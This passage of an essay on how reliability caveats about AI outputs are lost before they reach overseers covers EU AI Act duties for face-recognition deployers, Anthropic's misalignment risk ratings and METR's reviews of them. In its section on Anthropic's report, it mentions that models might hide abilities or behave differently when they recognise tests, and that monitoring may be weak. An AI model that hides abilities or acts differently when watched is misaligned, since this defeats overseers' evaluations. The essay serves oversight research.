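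| 14 | Mainly the provider | Design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and disregard a result |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months |

If everyone complies, the overseer has both the information and the authority. This addresses the four-step argument, but only within the organisation that uses the system.

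The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. A police force that runs a face search is a deployer. A prosecutor who finds the result in a case file and a judge who relies on it to sign a warrant probably aren't. None of the three articles requires the police to send the accuracy figures or a note about the image along with the name. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a company takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands a system, substantially modifies it or turns it to a high-risk use. Forwarding a result by email doesn't meet any of these conditions.

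A few provisions could help later readers indirectly. Under Article 14, two qualified people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric system before the deployer acts on it, although lawmakers may exempt police if they consider this disproportionate. Article 26 forbids police to base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a face search of recorded images. It also requires them to document each search in the police file, so a prosecutor who reads the whole file should learn that software was involved. But the word "solely" still allows the mistake made in the Detroit and Jacksonville Beach cases, where a lineup built around the match counted as further evidence.

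Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. The right covers the deployer's decisions. If the deployer passes its result to another organisation, which then makes the decision, the person may have no such right under this article.

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amendment adopted in May 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, including biometric ones, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties on human oversight did not change.

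One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". The unfinished standards could still require systems to print their main caveats on every result that a user exports, which would at least get the caveats through the first handoff.

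The Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content already apply, and since 2 December 2026 they have also covered certain systems that were on the market before August. Providers must mark the content in a form that software can detect, so the label can travel with the file. But the label only shows where the content came from, and the rules don't require one for a face match because it is not generated content.

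### What a verdict leaves out

People who oversee AI developers also depend on others' summaries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, including through misalignment, which means that a model has aims its developers did not intend. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Few legislators will read the full 186-page report, and they are more likely to hear about the change in rating.

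That one word depends on many claims, each stated with its own degree of confidence. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It supports this with four narrower arguments, two of which conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can together support a stronger conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent.

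Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds of misalignment start at even and each argument against it divides them by three. Four independent arguments would bring the chance of misalignment down to about 1%. If all four depended on the same assumption, they would count as one, and the chance would still be 25%. A reader who is told only that the chance is "low" cannot ask which figure is closer to the truth.

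Anthropic also lists four limitations:

- Its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.
- Their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- They might recognise tests more often than it believes, and so behave differently in them.
- Some misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"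 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

"METR agrees that the risk is low" accurately summarizes the verdict, but the reason for the verdict affects how long it will last. The next table uses invented figures for two models. The risk is the product of the first three rows.

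| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance that it could cause a catastrophe if misaligned | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance that the safeguards would then fail | 50% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Risk if the second row rises to 40% | 4% | 0.02% |

The two models are equally safe today. If their successors are more capable and nothing else changes, the risk from model A rises 400-fold, while the risk from model B only doubles. METR's reasons suggest a case more like model A, where a verdict of "low" goes out of date as capabilities improve. An official who had only the verdict might treat it as a finding about the company's safety methods and see no need to ask again.

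The review had caveats of its own. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change.

METR had already assessed the verdict and the evidence separately in a May 2026 review of the previous report. METR (2026) accepted that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research and development, but said that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in that report. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR reached the same verdict using other evidence, including its own tests. Anyone who passed on only "METR agrees" would have left out both its doubts about the report's evidence and its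 reliance on other evidence.

### Did the reasons reach the press?

The October review seems to have attracted no news stories of its own, so we can't tell which parts reporters would have kept. Newsletters did discuss it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers it under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". This keeps both the verdict and the criticism, which is good for a heading, but leaves out why the risk was low.

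METR's next assessment, in November, received more attention. It estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide uncertainty range for this estimate, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. A year's progress at the old rate would now take between four and about nine months.

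In the summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic is developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year". The summary omits the range and makes the comparison period vaguer, though the headline still attributes the claim with "group says". Like the health stories based on press releases, the summary preserved the claim better than the doubt about it.

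### Bringing overseers to the evidence

If reliability information gets lost before it reaches overseers, one solution is to give them more direct access to it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access to its information similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so evaluators would study that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its risk analyses.

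This should make METR's judgements better informed, but readers still depend on what METR can pass on to them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and without seeing it, outsiders cannot check whether they would have chosen the same one. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

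Access also does not give the evaluators power to act on what they find. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a regulator's legal powers.

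Gyges is right about the missing authority, but an evaluator can still have some influence by publishing criticism, provided it reaches people who do have authority. On the same day as its November assessment, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A legislator who heard only that the risk was low would have no reason to ask what Anthropic should do about the threshold.

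### Giving the first reader a veto

Police and hospitals could give more authority to the person who first sees the AI result. Radiologists already have much of this authority, since they can leave a false alarm out of the report. A face examiner who sees twenty similar candidates from a blurred still could refuse to send any name to the investigator.

But the first reader should not make the whole decision, because other people know more about the rest of the case. In Robert Dillon's case, the sergeant who ran the search may not have known about the evidence in Dillon's favour, and Dillon's lawyers say the investigator did not have the full list of candidates.

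A veto suits this division of knowledge better. The examiner can stop a weak result from leaving the office but cannot authorise an arrest. If the examiner stops a result, nobody can later pass it on without its caveat. However, investigators never see some leads they could have checked safely, and the examiner cannot always know which those are.

### Asking the source

Another option is to let later readers ask whoever ran the system. This takes little effort and can recover details that no standard form would include. But, as with the optional annexes proposed for intelligence assessments, readers will ask only if they already suspect a problem, so the message must at least mention the software and name someone to call.

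The records also have to be kept long enough. The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months, even shorter than Detroit's one year. Detroit police arrested Williams about ten months after the search that produced his name, so a deployer that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them before the arrest. Keeping the logs until the case closes would solve this.

### Relying on better systems

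Lost caveats would matter less if AI systems made fewer mistakes. If a system were right 99.9% of the time on the cases people gave it, a reviewer who approved everything would let through one mistake per 1,000 cases. That may be acceptable for sorting post, but not necessarily for arrests. The images used for arrests are also often much worse than those in accuracy tests.

Better calibration by itself does little for later readers. Even accurate percentages from the system cannot help a judge if the investigator describes a 60% match and a 99% match in the same words.

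Calibration helps more if the system uses its own confidence to decide whether to return a result. A face search could return no names when every candidate falls below a set probability. Like the examiner's veto, this would protect people even if nobody who later received the results read the warnings. A strict threshold might have kept Williams's name out of the investigation, but it would also hide the right person in another case with an equally poor image.
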